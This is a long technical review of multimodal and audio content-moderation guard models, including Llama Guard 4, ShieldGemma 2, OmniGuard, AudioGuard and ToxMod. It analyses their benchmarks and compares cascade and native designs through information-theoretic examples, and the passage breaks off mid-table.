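Llama Guard 4, a 12-billion-parameter model that Meta released in April 2025, checks conversations between a user and an assistant. The software cuts each image into square tiles, adds a shrunken copy of the whole image, and converts them into units that the model processes in the same sequence as the words. The prompt also contains a list of harm categories, which the operator can edit. The model outputs "safe" or "unsafe" and, if unsafe, lists the categories the content violates.

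According to Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats*, Llama Guard 4 judges the text and image of a prompt together and is not designed to classify an image alone. It could therefore check a user's question about the wheelie-bin meme, but it would be a poor choice for a social network that needs to check the meme itself. Zhu and colleagues report that it had an average F1 score of 39 out of 100 on five image benchmarks, three of which consist of images without text, and *SingGuard* (2026) also found it weak on images alone. These scores show that the model is a bad image filter, as Meta had already indicated, but they don't reveal much about how well it judges text and images together.

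Meta's own results on that job are modest. According to its model card, reproduced in project-free-llama's *Llama Guard 4 12B*, the guard caught 41% of an assistant's unsafe replies and wrongly flagged 9% of safe ones when the prompt included one image. With several images, it caught 61% and again wrongly flagged 9%. For English text alone, it caught 69% and wrongly flagged 11%. The tests may differ in difficulty, but another plausible reason for the gap is that the training data contained about three text-only examples for every example with an image. People labeled the data, according to NVIDIA's *meta / llama-guard-4-12b*.

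Google's *ShieldGemma 2* (2025) describes a guard that does judge pictures by themselves. It has 4 billion parameters and takes one image and one written policy, such as a ban on gratuitous violence, followed by a question asking whether the image violates the policy. The answer has to begin with "Yes" or "No". The software turns the model's preference between these words into a score:

score = (e^(LL(Yes)/T) + α) / (e^(LL(Yes)/T) + e^(LL(No)/T) + 2α).

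LL is the log likelihood that the model assigns to each word. T controls how sharply the score responds to the difference between these log likelihoods, and a larger α pulls the score towards one half.

Here too, Google used text to select some of the training data. It generated about 10,000 synthetic images for each of three policies, on sexual content, dangerous content and violence. For real photographs, it sampled from a collection of about 10 billion captioned images, ran a text safety classifier on the captions, and kept images whose captions had more than a 10% estimated chance of a violation, then chose 120,000 of these at random. A larger multimodal model, Gemini 2 Flash, labelled the training images.

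Roblox's pipeline took its labels from text, whereas Google used text only to choose real images. In Google's data, an innocent picture with an alarming caption could therefore still get the label "safe". But a violent photograph with a harmless caption, such as "Saturday in town", would probably not make it into the sample. The synthetic images may fill some of this gap.

On Google's internal test, the F1 scores were 89 for sexual content, 94 for dangerous content and 85 for violence. The test images came from a synthetic pipeline much like the one that supplied training data. On an outside benchmark that Google relabelled under its own policies, the score for sexual content was 64, ahead of GPT-4o mini's 57. After relabelling, the benchmark had too few dangerous or violent images for a useful F1 score in those categories.

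*ShieldGemma 2* also states that its model does not cover harm that comes from combining a picture with text written over it, as in the wheelie-bin meme.

Newer image guards have more data and more flexible policies. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Model* (2026) takes a prompt and, optionally, an image, a reply and a custom policy. People labelled much of its training data, and language models labelled some of the rest. To protect its human labellers, NVIDIA told them to skip very graphic images, so some of the worst material has the fewest human labels. The guard caught 55% of the requests in MM-SafetyBench, a set of image-and-text requests that are all unsafe. It flagged between 0.1% and 6% of the inputs in three ordinary benchmarks that NVIDIA assumed to be harmless.

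For *SafeAtlas-VL*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) built a much larger training set of 1.5 million examples based on about 747,000 images. Two general models provided the image-only labels. For users' requests and assistants' replies, the team combined the verdicts of three existing guard models, including Llama Guard 4, and turned their disagreements into a five-level scale from clearly safe to clearly unsafe. One of these guards accepts only text, so it judged requests about pictures without the pictures.

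The problem is milder than in Roblox's pipeline because the other two guards received the image and could label it differently. Human reviewers judged 94% of 4,500 sampled examples correct. The largest model trained on this data beat the previous best by about 4% in F1, but the labels still contain any mistakes the three guards share.

### Guard models for every medium

OmniGuard (December 2025) is built on Qwen2.5-Omni, a general model that accepts text, images, video and audio. It comes in versions with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters, trained on more than 210,000 examples that each had a safety label and, where relevant, the categories violated. A larger "expert" model received the content with its correct label and wrote an explanation, which OmniGuard learned to produce.

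*OmniGuard* reports that training the 7-billion-parameter version on explanations as well as labels raised its average F1 slightly, from 74.0 to 75.2 on images and from 63.7 to 65.8 on audio. On images, the smaller version matched a general model almost 80 times its size.

The audio average combines widely different scores. The larger version scored 88 on WildGuardMix-TTS, a set of written prompts read aloud by speech synthesis software, but only 44 on the English part of MuTox, a dataset of toxic and harmless utterances. Zhu and colleagues found the same pattern with their newer guard, GuardReasoner-Omni, which scored almost 100 on one set of spoken attacks and 45 on MuTox, even though its training data included examples from MuTox. Part of the gap may come from the base rate, which affects F1. Even so, scores on text read aloud are a poor way to judge these guards, because they have the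 same limitation as OpenAI's synthetic tests.

One of OmniGuard's experiments suggests that these models also rely mainly on words. It compared versions of the guard trained with one medium left out. Versions trained with audio averaged 64.6 on audio, and the version trained without it scored 65.1. But leaving out text made the guard worse at the synthetic speech test. What it had learned about harmful writing carried over to harmful speech, and the audio examples added little. At least some of those examples were themselves synthetic speech, so they may have contained little about tone for the model to learn.

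OmniGuard's developers wanted it to catch inputs that are harmful only in combination, such as the sentence "I want to fly" with a picture of someone standing on a rooftop. *Omni-UBench* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 general and specialised models on benchmarks including SIUO, in which the text and image are each safe alone but unsafe together. OmniGuard's larger version caught 8% of these cases. The larger GuardReasoner-Omni caught 73%, but it was also far more likely to flag content in general. When the researchers paired harmless pictures with wording typical of attacks, such as a request for detailed steps to perform the activity shown, GuardReasoner-Omni flagged 74% of the pairs, against 3% for OmniGuard.

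Specialised training did not guarantee a better guard either. The general model MiMo-V2.5 scored highest, with 92 out of 100, on a combined measure of catching harm, passing harmless content and avoiding decisions based on superficial cues. The best specialised guard, the larger version of OmniGuard, scored 86.

The researchers also replaced recordings with silence, which a guard should not flag. OmniGuard flagged none of the silent clips. MiniCPM-o-4.5, a general model, also flagged none at first, but it flagged 96% after the researchers trained it as a guard on their own data. Most of the examples in that data were unsafe, so the model may have learned to treat any recording as a warning sign.

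## The case for using both and combining the results

Supporters of hybrids, which run a cascade and a native classifier on the same recording, argue that two specialised checks are easier to build than one model that does both jobs. A gunfire detector can be trained on recordings of gunfire and a text classifier on labelled text, and both kinds of data are fairly easy to find. Kang and colleagues point out that training a single model requires recordings in which people have labelled the sounds and the meaning of the words together, and these are expensive to produce.

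A single model can also get worse at one job while it gets better at another. *From Failure Taxonomy to Intervention* (Ye, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that TikTok developed to moderate video and live streams from sound, pictures and text together. Training it to follow instructions raised its score on a test of audio understanding from 34 to 71, but its error rate on a multilingual transcription test rose from 29% to 35%. An extra training step cut that error rate to 18%, but it rose back to 34% after instruction training. In a hybrid, engineers can improve the other components without changing the speech recognition model. Ye and colleagues still prefer the single model, partly because it can interpret risky words using the sound and picture as context.

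### How AudioGuard works

AudioGuard, which Kang and colleagues published in April 2026, is a hybrid for checking what goes into and comes out of voice assistants, voice-cloning services and voice chat. It works as follows:

1. SoundGuard, the native half, passes the waveform through an encoder originally trained to tell speakers apart. A small head then gives a score from 0 to 1 for each of a long list of cues. These include a child's voice, the voices of more than 6,000 public figures, and sounds such as gunfire, screams and breaking in.
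2. ContentGuard, the cascade half, transcribes the same audio with Whisper.
3. TextGuard, a small language model with a classification head, scores the transcript for 15 kinds of harm, including fraud, harassment and terrorism.
4. A list of rules, in order of priority, turns the two sets of scores into a decision to allow the clip, block it or send it for review.

The two halves can run at the same time. To prepare TextGuard for transcription errors, the researchers converted some of its training text to speech and back. This raised its average accuracy on the spoken parts of their benchmark from 0.917 to 0.948.

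Each rule r is a set of thresholds that the scores must all reach:

φᵣ(s, c) = (sₖ ≥ τₖ for every k in Sᵣ) ∧ (c_ℓ ≥ τ_ℓ for every ℓ in Cᵣ).

Here s is the list of sound scores and c the list of content scores. Sᵣ and Cᵣ are the cues and harms that the rule uses, each τ is a threshold, and ∧ means "and". A rule against sexual content in a child's voice could be

φ = (s_child ≥ 0.5) ∧ (c_sexual ≥ 0.5).

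If a clip scores 0.83 for a child's voice and 0.64 for sexual content, both scores reach their thresholds, so the rule applies and the system blocks the clip. If an adult says the same words and the child score is 0.12, the rule does not apply, and a dating service could allow the clip. The rule would also not apply to a clip that scores 0.49 for a child's voice and 0.97 for sexual content, although most operators would want someone to listen to it. They could add another rule that sends clips to review when the child score is above 0.2.

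A child's voice is not a violation by itself, and on a dating service neither is sexual talk, but the two together are. A system that flags a clip only when the transcript or the audio is a violation by itself would miss this. A rule that combines content scores from the transcript with cues from the sound can catch it. Such a rule can also reproduce either simpler design, by using only the content scores (a cascade) or only the sound cues (a native detector).

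But a rule can use only the sounds that SoundGuard has a label for, and menace is not one of them. AudioGuard would therefore very probably treat a threatening "I know where you live" the same as a friendly one. To fix this, the operator would need to add a cue for menace and train it on labelled recordings, which are scarce.

### What AudioGuard's results measure

Kang and colleagues tested AudioGuard on their own benchmark, AudioSafetyBench, and on four benchmarks from other researchers. They based AudioSafetyBench on the published policies of more than 20 platforms. It has 13,535 clips in English, and much of the speech is synthetic, including imitations of public figures. The rivals were general models that accept audio, such as Google's Gemini 3 and OpenAI's GPT-Audio. The accuracy scores were:

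| Test | AudioGuard | Gemini 3 | GPT-Audio |
|---|---|---|---|
| AudioSafetyBench: speech | 0.832 | 0.357 | 0.289 |
| AudioSafetyBench: non-speech sounds | 0.876 | 0.749 | 0.720 |
| AudioSafetyBench: ElevenLabs voices | 0.890 | 0.732 | 0.400 |
| Mean of the four outside benchmarks | 0.876 | 0.836 | 0.823 |
| Mean of all seven tests | 0.871 | 0.740 | 0.672 |
| Seconds per clip | 1.4 | 3.2 | 2.5 |

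AudioGuard leads Gemini 3 by 13 points overall, but its lead averages 25 points on the researchers' own benchmark and only 4 on the others.

On AudioSafetyBench, an answer about a spoken clip counts as correct only if both the sound label and the content label are right. For speech, the sound label is the speaker's identity, and the general models were prompted to name the celebrity or answer "Child" or "Unknown Speaker". Gemini 3 classified the content's safety correctly in 93.4% of clips, almost the same as TextGuard's 93.6%, but it identified the speaker correctly in only 35.7%, against 83.2% for SoundGuard. The gap on speech therefore comes mostly from recognising voices.

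Recognising voices matters a great deal to a voice-cloning service that has to stop people from copying a politician, but less in game chat, where a call for terrorism breaks the rules whoever makes it. A model that blocked such a clip but named the wrong speaker would get no credit on this benchmark.

The researchers also trained SoundGuard on a fixed list of public figures and added names that were missing, whereas the general models received only a prompt. An audio-language model trained on the same recordings might close much of the gap. The prompt also had no line for naming a sound such as gunfire. Kang and colleagues do not explain how they scored the general models' answers on clips without speech.

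The choice of clips works against cascades. The researchers kept an unsafe clip only if off-the-shelf moderation of its transcript had missed it and human reviewers judged it a clear violation. This makes the test hard, but it also means the benchmark can't show how often a transcript is enough in ordinary use. TextGuard did so well from transcripts alone that the words in these clips must still have carried a lot of information. The off-the-shelf tool may have missed many of the clips because it was weak or because its policy was different.

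The main results show that AudioGuard beats general models given a prompt, but they don't show how much it gains from combining its two halves, because they include neither a transcript-only system nor SoundGuard alone. The paper's appendix tests the halves separately, but it scores TextGuard on content labels and SoundGuard on sound labels, not on the final decision to allow or block. Combining them certainly helps in some cases, because a transcript of a gunshot is empty. How much it helps on a real platform depends on how many violations are of this kind, which the benchmark was not designed to estimate.

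Some of the scores contradict one another. On the ElevenLabs clips, AudioGuard scores 0.890 for getting both labels right, but SoundGuard scores 0.790 for the sound label alone. A system can't get both labels right more often than it gets one of them right. If 0.790 is correct, AudioGuard's lead over Gemini 3 on those clips is at most 6 points, not 16. For clips without speech, where only the sound label counts, the paper gives Gemini 3's score as both 0.749 and 0.573, and SoundGuard's accuracy as both 0.815 and 0.875.

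The speed comparison is also uneven, because Kang and colleagues ran AudioGuard on their own graphics processor but timed Gemini 3 and GPT-Audio as remote services, so those times include network delay. Two smaller general models were faster than AudioGuard, at about a second or less per clip, but their average accuracy was only about 0.5.

In the appendix, AudioGuard averaged 0.866 on the three parts of AudioSafetyBench with every threshold set to 0.5. It scored above 0.8 at 0.3 and 0.7, but only 0.358 at 0.1 and 0.404 at 0.9, so an operator building a similar hybrid would need to tune the thresholds carefully. Adding background noise lowered AudioGuard's score on speech from 0.832 to 0.793. The cascade half was much weaker outside English, the only language in TextGuard's training data. TextGuard's F1 score was 0.862 in English, 0.692 in French and 0.562 in Hindi, though it beat the model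 it was built from in all 17 languages.

### How much a second check helps

The simplest hybrid flags a clip when either check flags it. Suppose that the cascade misses 20% of harmful clips and the native classifier misses 30%. The hybrid misses only the clips that both miss. If m₁ and m₂ are the two miss rates and ρ is the correlation between the misses, that share is

m₁m₂ + ρ√(m₁(1 − m₁)m₂(1 − m₂)).

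If the misses are independent, ρ is zero and the hybrid misses 0.2 × 0.3, or 6%. That is a large improvement, but it depends on the assumption of independence:

| Relation between the misses | Harmful clips that the hybrid misses |
|---|---|
| They never coincide | 0% |
| Independent | 6% |
| Moderately correlated (ρ = 0.3) | 11.5% |
| The native classifier misses everything the cascade misses | 20% |

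In the last case the native classifier adds nothing. Something close to this could happen if engineers train the native classifier on the cascade's labels, as Roblox did with its first version. Loud background noise can also make both checks fail at once. Misses should overlap least when the checks cover different things, such as slurs and gunshots, or the words and the voice in OpenAI's safeguards for GPT-4o.

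Checks on words and tone probably fall somewhere in between. Carter Huffman, chief technology officer of the voice moderation company Modulate, explains in AI Engineering Podcast's *Taming Voice Complexity with Dynamic Ensembles at Modulate* (2026) that the sentiment of people's words and the emotion in their voices are related. Modulate uses this relationship to find faults. If its emotion model reports anger on every poor-quality call, whatever the words, the engineers suspect the model. Angry words usually come in an angry voice, so both checks should catch the obvious cases, but a quiet threat in ordinary words could get past both.

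False alarms can add up as well. If each check wrongly flags 1% of harmless clips, the hybrid wrongly flags between 1% and 2% of them. In a set of 100,000 clips, 1,000 of them harmful, the cascade alone would catch 800 and wrongly flag 990, for a precision of 45%. If the two checks' errors are independent, the hybrid would catch 940 and wrongly flag about 1,970, and precision would fall to 32%. If their misses overlap completely but their false alarms remain independent, the hybrid would catch only 800, and precision would fall to 29%.

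An operator could also have caught more harmful clips by lowering the cascade's threshold and accepting more false positives. A fair test would therefore give the hybrid and the single check the same total false positive rate, for example by setting each half of the hybrid to about 0.5% and the single check to 1%, but published comparisons rarely do this.

An operator can instead require both checks to flag a clip. If their errors are independent, this catches 0.8 × 0.7, or 56%, of harmful clips and wrongly flags only about 10 of the 99,000 harmless ones. That could suit automatic muting, where a wrong flag directly affects a user. The platform could send clips that only one check flags to human moderators.

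### Amazon's combined score

Amazon began selling a detector that uses both sound and words in July 2023, according to AWS's *Amazon Transcribe supports Toxicity Detection for spoken conversations* (2023). The service combines the evidence earlier than AudioGuard does. AWS describes these steps:

1. The software splits the audio into segments and extracts acoustic features from each one.
2. It transcribes the audio and extracts features from the text.
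3. A model combines the acoustic features, the text features and the context of the conversation. It returns a score for overall toxicity and one for each of seven categories, such as threats and insults.

AudioGuard judges each half separately and then applies rules to the verdicts. Amazon's model receives the features themselves, so it could learn that "I know where you live" is more dangerous in a slow, low voice, even without a separate label for menace. But the operator can't tell from the score whether the words or the voice caused a flag. A moderator gets the start and end times of the segment and has to listen to it.

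AWS has not published a comparison with a transcript-only version, so the benefit of the acoustic features is unknown. It tested toxic speech detection on a synthetic dataset, partly to spare people from reading offensive statements aloud. With a threshold of 0.6, the service correctly labelled at least 61% of the statements about each of 13 identity groups. Synthetic speech is a poor test of tone, for the same reasons as in OpenAI's evaluations. For harmless speech, AWS used natural recordings, and the service correctly passed at least 94% of them for each of 65 demographic groups of speakers.

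Small error rates per turn add up quickly over a conversation. AWS estimates that within five turns of about 20 words each, the service has a 90% chance of detecting someone who uses toxic language and a 23% chance of penalising someone who doesn't, which it calls low. Five turns of that length take less than a minute to speak, and 23% corresponds to a false positive rate of only about 5% per turn. If 100 of 10,000 speakers are abusive, the service would flag 90 of them along with about 2,280 innocent people, so fewer than 4% of the flagged speakers would be abusive. These results are useful for choosing which recordings a moderator should hear, but they would be a bad basis for automatic penalties, and AWS recommends human review. The service also supports only US English.

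### How ToxMod decides what to examine

Modulate's product ToxMod moderates voice chat in games including Call of Duty and Grand Theft Auto Online. It combines checks in stages, so that the expensive ones run on only a small part of the audio. Modulate's *Voice Chat Moderation Is More Than Mere Transcription* describes three of them:

1. Software on the player's own device discards silence. It then estimates the speaker's emotion from intonation, makes guesses about age and other characteristics from the voice, and produces a rough transcript focused on signs of toxicity.
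2. If something seems wrong, the device sends the audio to Modulate's servers, where larger models check it again and take the player's past offences into account.
3. If the case is still unclear, the game company's human moderators receive the details, including a transcript. Their decisions become training data for the earlier stages.

By this account, ToxMod uses both sound and words to decide what to examine further. Modulate's other documents are less clear. *Meta's Preferred Voice Moderation Solution* says the first step removes silence and background noise, and mentions tone analysis only in the second. The company's patent, quoted in Patent Arcade's *Modulate, Inc. receives patent on machine learning-based toxic speech moderation system*, claims a first stage that passes on speech above a toxicity threshold. The claim covers any method of estimating toxicity, so it doesn't show whether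 that stage analyzes tone. Where the first stage runs also varies by customer. Modulate's *Privacy and Data management* says some customers send all their audio to the servers.

The first stage limits what the whole system can catch, because later stages never receive the clips it drops. If the first stage passes on 90% of harmful clips and the next catches 80% of those, the system catches at most 72%, however good its human moderators are. The benefit is less work for the larger models. If the first stage passes on 5% of harmless clips, they process only 5,850 of the 100,000 clips in the earlier example. A first stage that used only a rough transcript would probably drop the quiet "I know where you live". One that also used intonation would have a better chance of catching it, but might still miss it because the voice is calm.

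In the later stages, audio can also show that suspicious words are harmless. Modulate gives the example of a swear word used in a cheer rather than an insult. Pappas (2021) explains in *How ToxMod Learned to Listen* that ToxMod also considers how other players react, such as whether they laugh or suddenly go quiet. It combines these signals with the transcript in a risk score, so no single word is certain to trigger a flag. ToxMod still relies partly on speech recognition. AWS reports that Modulate uses Amazon Transcribe alongside large language models and its own audio models. It also reports that game companies get results in under 40 seconds.

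In January 2026, Modulate (2026) announced Velma 2.0, which expands the system behind ToxMod and has more than 100 component models. Huffman explains that the software chooses a few small models that suit the audio, such as those for noisy phone calls, and occasionally runs a large one to check them. An earlier version chose its models only once, at the start of a conversation, and performed very badly when that choice was wrong.

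The developer documentation gives a different picture of how much the sound matters. Modulate's *What is Velma?* describes a model that analyses tone and emotion as well as words. But Modulate's *Velma Triage* states that the service evaluates behaviours "against the transcript", and according to Modulate's *Capabilities*, the labels for emotion, accent and synthetic voices are off by default. In a sample customer service call, the software labels a caller "Frustrated", but the only reason given for predicting that the caller will leave is that they talked about cancelling. If the emotion label never affects the verdict, the service is a cascade with extra information attached. Modulate sells Velma for many uses besides games, so ToxMod may work differently.

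The public evidence on results is inconclusive. AWS reports that players' exposure to toxic speech in Call of Duty: Modern Warfare III fell by up to 50% after the game's publisher, Activision, introduced ToxMod. No published test shows how much of that fall a cascade could have achieved.

A hybrid also gives up one of the cascade's advantages, since a cascade's text classifier never receives the speaker's voice. Modulate uses the voice to estimate age, gender and ethnicity, and acknowledges that these guesses can be wrong and can stereotype people, such as by misjudging the gender of a transgender player. For up to three years after a player was last online, it stores the estimated probabilities that the player is underage and that others perceive the player's voice as female. An operator could avoid much of this by limiting the audio in its rules to sounds such as gunfire and screams, but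 it would lose the rule about sexual content in a child's voice.

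## What speech loses when it becomes a transcript

Adding a check on the sound is worthwhile only if the transcript leaves out something that would change the verdict. A plain transcript leaves out a lot:

| What disappears | How it can change the verdict |
|---|---|
| Tone, pace and loudness | "I know where you live" can be a threat or the offer of a lift. |
| Emphasis | "I never said I'd hurt *you*" suggests that the speaker will hurt someone else. |
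| The speaker's age and identity | Sexual talk in a child's voice is far more serious than the same words from an adult. |
| Overlapping voices | Six players shouting at one victim can become a single garbled line. |
| Non-speech sounds | A gunshot or a scream may leave no trace in the text. |

Some speech recognition systems restore part of what a transcript loses by adding speaker labels and timestamps, which show long pauses. Non-speech sounds are the clearest reason to classify audio directly, and AudioGuard's sound detector identified most of them. When a clip contains words, it is harder to tell how much the sound matters.

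### Acoustic surplus

Suppose a moderator has to guess which clips are harmful, first from the transcripts alone and then from the recordings. The recordings will usually leave the moderator less unsure. The acoustic surplus is the size of this improvement, or the information about the correct label that the recording holds and the transcript does not. Billa (2026), in *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis*, defines it as

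ΔI = I(A;Y) − I(T;Y),

where A is the audio, T the transcript and Y the correct label. I(X;Y) is the mutual information between X and Y, which measures how much knowing X reduces uncertainty about Y:

I(X;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X).

H(Y) is the uncertainty about the label before seeing X, and H(Y|X) is the average uncertainty that remains afterward. Both are measured in bits, and one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss.

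A transcript can't contain more information about the label than the audio does, because speech recognition computes the transcript from the audio. Anyone who has the recording can run the same software and get the same transcript. This is the data processing inequality, I(T;Y) ≤ I(A;Y), where T is the transcript, A is the audio and Y is the label. Speech recognition also uses knowledge from its training, such as that "live" is more likely than "leave" after "I know where you". This can make the text easier to classify, but it is knowledge about English in general and adds no new evidence about the clip.

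In a hypothetical set of 1,000 clips, the words alone determine the label for 900. The other 100 all have the transcript "I know where you live", and half of these are threats, which a listener could recognise from the tone. A moderator who reads only the transcripts has no uncertainty about the 900 clips and one bit of uncertainty about each of the other 100. Hearing the recordings would remove those 100 bits, so the acoustic surplus is 100/1,000, or 0.1 bits per clip.

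Even a perfect text classifier has to give the 100 identical transcripts the same verdict. It therefore makes 50 errors, which are all misses if it passes the clips and all false alarms if it flags them. An audio classifier that reads the tone correctly 90% of the time makes only 10 errors on these clips. But it may be worse at recognising words:

| System | Errors on the 900 clips | Errors on the 100 clips | Total errors |
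|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect text classifier | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| Audio classifier that is perfect on words | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Audio classifier that misjudges 5% of the 900 | 45 | 10 | 55 |

Converting speech to text can therefore lose information without making moderation worse. The surplus is 0.1 bits whichever system the company uses, because it measures what the best possible classifier could gain from the sound. The number of errors depends on the classifiers the company actually has.

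In this example, the audio classifier makes fewer errors overall if it misjudges fewer than 40 of the 900 unambiguous clips, or about 4.4%. If only 20 of the 1,000 clips were ambiguous, the text classifier would make 10 errors, and the audio classifier would have to misjudge fewer than 8 of the other 980, or about 0.8%, to do better. The rarer the ambiguous clips are, the more accurate the audio classifier has to be on the rest. Real text classifiers also misjudge some unambiguous clips, which raises these limits.

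In *What Do Prosody and Text Convey?*, Yadavalli, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) estimated how much information audio adds to the transcripts of single sentences from television and podcasts. They trained GPT-2 models on the transcripts and speech encoders on the audio, and used the classifiers' losses to estimate the remaining uncertainty. The audio added roughly 0.20 bits of information about whether a sentence was sarcastic, 0.46 bits about which of ten emotions it expressed, and 0.38 bits about whether it was a question.

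Half of the clips in the sarcasm test were sarcastic, so the initial uncertainty was one bit. The audio carried more than ten times as much information about sarcasm as the text did, but even the best audio classifier removed only about 22% of the uncertainty. The text was much more useful for recognising questions, which often have a distinctive word order, than for detecting sarcasm.

These figures depend on the models as well as on the speech. GPT-2 is an old language model, and a stronger one could extract more from the words, which would reduce the estimated surplus. Yadavalli and colleagues also point out that earlier sentences would help clarify the meaning. "I really love this place!" is ambiguous on its own, but less so after a complaint about the food. A moderation system that keeps the whole conversation would probably lose less by relying on transcripts than one that checks each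 sentence separately.

### Do audio-language models use the extra information?

Billa tested whether audio-language models gain anything from the sound of speech that a cascade, which transcribes the speech and then works from the text, would miss. The hypothesis was that when the sound adds almost nothing to the transcript, the two should give the same answers, including the same wrong ones.

A fair test needs both systems to use the same language model, because otherwise one may reason better than the other. Billa therefore paired each of three open audio models (Ultravox, Qwen2-Audio and Phi-4-Multimodal) with a cascade that used Whisper for speech recognition and the same language model as the audio model. Ultravox, for example, is built on Llama 3.1 8B, so its cascade used Whisper followed by that model. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, a closed model, had no exact match.

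Four of the six tasks, which covered trivia, news topics, sentiment and common sense, could be answered from the words alone. Synthetic voices read their text aloud. The other two tasks used natural speech from television. One required identifying the speaker's emotion from seven options, and the other required judging whether the speaker was being sarcastic.

Billa measured agreement with Cohen's kappa,

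κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ),

where pₒ is the share of clips on which the two systems agree and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance. Ultravox and its partner scored 0.93 on news topics, 0.78 on common sense and 0.75 on sentiment. Agreement fell to 0.52 on emotion and 0.55 on sarcasm. Qwen2-Audio differed more from its partner, with scores between 0.54 and 0.85 on the tasks that the words could settle and only 0.05 on sarcasm.

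When Billa compared Ultravox with a cascade built on a different language model, their agreement on sarcasm was 0.25, versus 0.55 when both used the same language model. Without the matched test, much of this difference would have looked like an effect of direct access to audio.

When Ultravox and its partner both misjudged a news topic, they chose the same wrong topic 96% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. The transcript was correct in 81% of these shared errors, so the language model's reasoning was at fault. In other cases, the same mishearing caused both errors. In one question, "mountie" became "Amante", which removed the clue that the answer was in Canada.

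Billa used an erasure test to find out whether the models depend on an internal version of the text. The test uses a mathematical method to find the directions in a model's internal numbers that predict the words, then removes them while the model runs. This cut the accuracy of Ultravox and Qwen2-Audio to between 0% and 0.3% on every task. On news topics, removing the same number of random directions lowered Ultravox's accuracy only from 82.9% to 78.9%.

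Billa concludes that both models need an internal text to reach their answers. The scores may be too low to prove this. Sentiment has only two options, so guessing would be right about half the time, and a model that scores 0% has probably stopped giving usable answers. The erasure also continued while the model was writing its answer, so it could have damaged the model's writing as well as its understanding of the audio.

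In a gentler test, Billa decoded the rough text that emerges inside Ultravox and gave it to a separate copy of Llama. On news topics, the copy's answers matched Ultravox's almost perfectly (agreement of 0.94), though only about a third of the decoded words appeared in the real transcript. A few words such as "football" can be enough to identify a topic. Agreement was only 0.14 on sentiment, where losing a "not" reverses the meaning.

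The results on emotion and sarcasm are less favourable to the audio models than the surplus would suggest:

| System | Emotion accuracy | Sarcasm accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Cascade of Whisper and Qwen2.5-7B | 51.8% | 60.0% |
| Ultravox | 39.8% | 57.7% |
| Qwen2-Audio | 43.6% | 52.8% |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 30.2% | 61.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 51.9% | 68.1% |

Only Gemini clearly beat the cascade, and only on sarcasm. This could be because it used the speaker's voice or because it has a better language model. The cascade in the table uses a different language model from the others, so the accuracy comparison is less controlled than the agreement comparison.

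Billa's explanation is that the models retain vocal cues but fail to use them. Simple linear predictors could still estimate loudness and, less accurately, pitch from the last layers of Ultravox and Qwen2-Audio. But when Billa erased these two cues from Ultravox, its accuracy fell by only 3 points on emotion and 4 on sarcasm. Erasing them from Qwen2-Audio lowered its emotion accuracy by 18 points, but random erasure lowered it by 24, so the drop doesn't show that the model used the cues. Billa also warns that the emotion results are fragile.

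Billa blames the training objectives rather than the design. One proposed remedy is to train models on pairs of recordings of the same sentence read in different tones, such as sincere and sarcastic. For moderation, the pair could be two readings of "I know where you live". Transcript-based labels like those Roblox used would be the same for both readings, which would train the model to ignore tone.

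Shao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *AzeroS*, provide some support for this explanation. They first trained an audio model only to respond to speech as its language model would respond to the transcript. They then added a second encoder for voices and trained the connection to it on recordings with labels for properties such as age, gender and emotion. The cascade used Whisper and the same language model, Qwen2.5-7B:

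| Test | Cascade | Audio model before voice training | Audio model after voice training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotion | 50.8 | 46.4 | 71.5 |
| Speaker's age | 36.4 | 34.6 | 61.3 |
| Speaker's gender | 28.4 | 30.5 | 86.8 |
| Understanding and answering spoken requests | 76.1 | 73.6 | 73.1 |

Before the voice training, the audio model recognised properties of the voice about as poorly as the cascade did. Afterwards it was far better than the cascade at this but still slightly worse at handling the words, as in the worked example. The extra encoder may explain part of the gain, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the training.

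A model that responds to the voice can also make mistakes because of it. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Hear What They Expect*, tested two newer models, Qwen2.5-Omni and Qwen3-Omni, on sarcasm in English and Mandarin. Adding audio to the transcript raised the average F1 score by 1 to 7 points. But with Qwen3-Omni, much of the change was fewer misses in exchange for more false alarms. In English, extra false alarms amounted to 9.8% of all clips, while misses fell by 7.5%.

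Half of the clips were sarcastic, which implies that the false positive rate rose by about 20 percentage points and recall rose by 15. If a threat detector changed by the same amounts on a service where 1% of 100,000 clips are threats, it would catch 150 more threats and wrongly flag about 19,400 more harmless clips. Adding audio would make such a detector almost useless for automatic penalties.

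Chen and colleagues traced the false alarms to a stereotype of expressive speech, with high pitch and irregular pauses. In the English recordings, sarcastic speech had a lower pitch than sincere speech. When they altered only the pitch and pauses of sincere clips, the models wrongly labelled up to 60% of them sarcastic. Gemini 3 Flash Preview responded similarly. So these models use vocal cues, unlike Ultravox in Billa's test, but they use them badly. A moderation model with the same bias might flag players for sounding excited.

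### Speech in noise

Background noise can hide the words as well as the tone. Researchers describe its level with the signal-to-noise ratio, which is 0 decibels (dB) when the speech and the noise are equally powerful and −10 dB when the noise is ten times as powerful as the speech.

Billa added babble from other voices to the synthetic speech and found that cascades lost less accuracy than audio models. At 0 dB, the cascade of Whisper and Qwen2.5-7B lost between 0.5 and 4.2 points, depending on the task, while the audio models lost between 3.9 and 12.7 points on sentiment and common sense. Gemini was 2 points ahead of the cascade on sentiment in clean audio but nearly 6 points behind at 0 dB. Billa attributes the cascade's smaller losses to Whisper's training on 680,000 hours of varied recordings.

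Two other studies from 2026 found the opposite. *Analyzing Error Propagation in Korean Spoken QA with ASR–LLM Cascades* (Jung and Choi, 2026) compared an audio model, Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, with a cascade of Whisper and Qwen2.5-7B. A synthetic voice read 1,500 Korean questions with noise added, and both systems also received a written passage containing the answer. The audio model did better at every noise level.

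Choi, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Text-Only Adapted Speech LLMs for Spoken Semantic Parsing*, tested the same two designs on turning voice commands into structured instructions, such as an action and the device it applies to. They trained both systems on the same written examples. The larger audio model, with 7 billion parameters, was better at recognising what the user wanted at every noise level, but its lead was less consistent on details such as names and dates.

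The scores below are percentages of correct answers, in clean audio and at 0 dB:

| Study and task | Cascade, clean | Cascade, noisy | Audio model, clean | Audio model, noisy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
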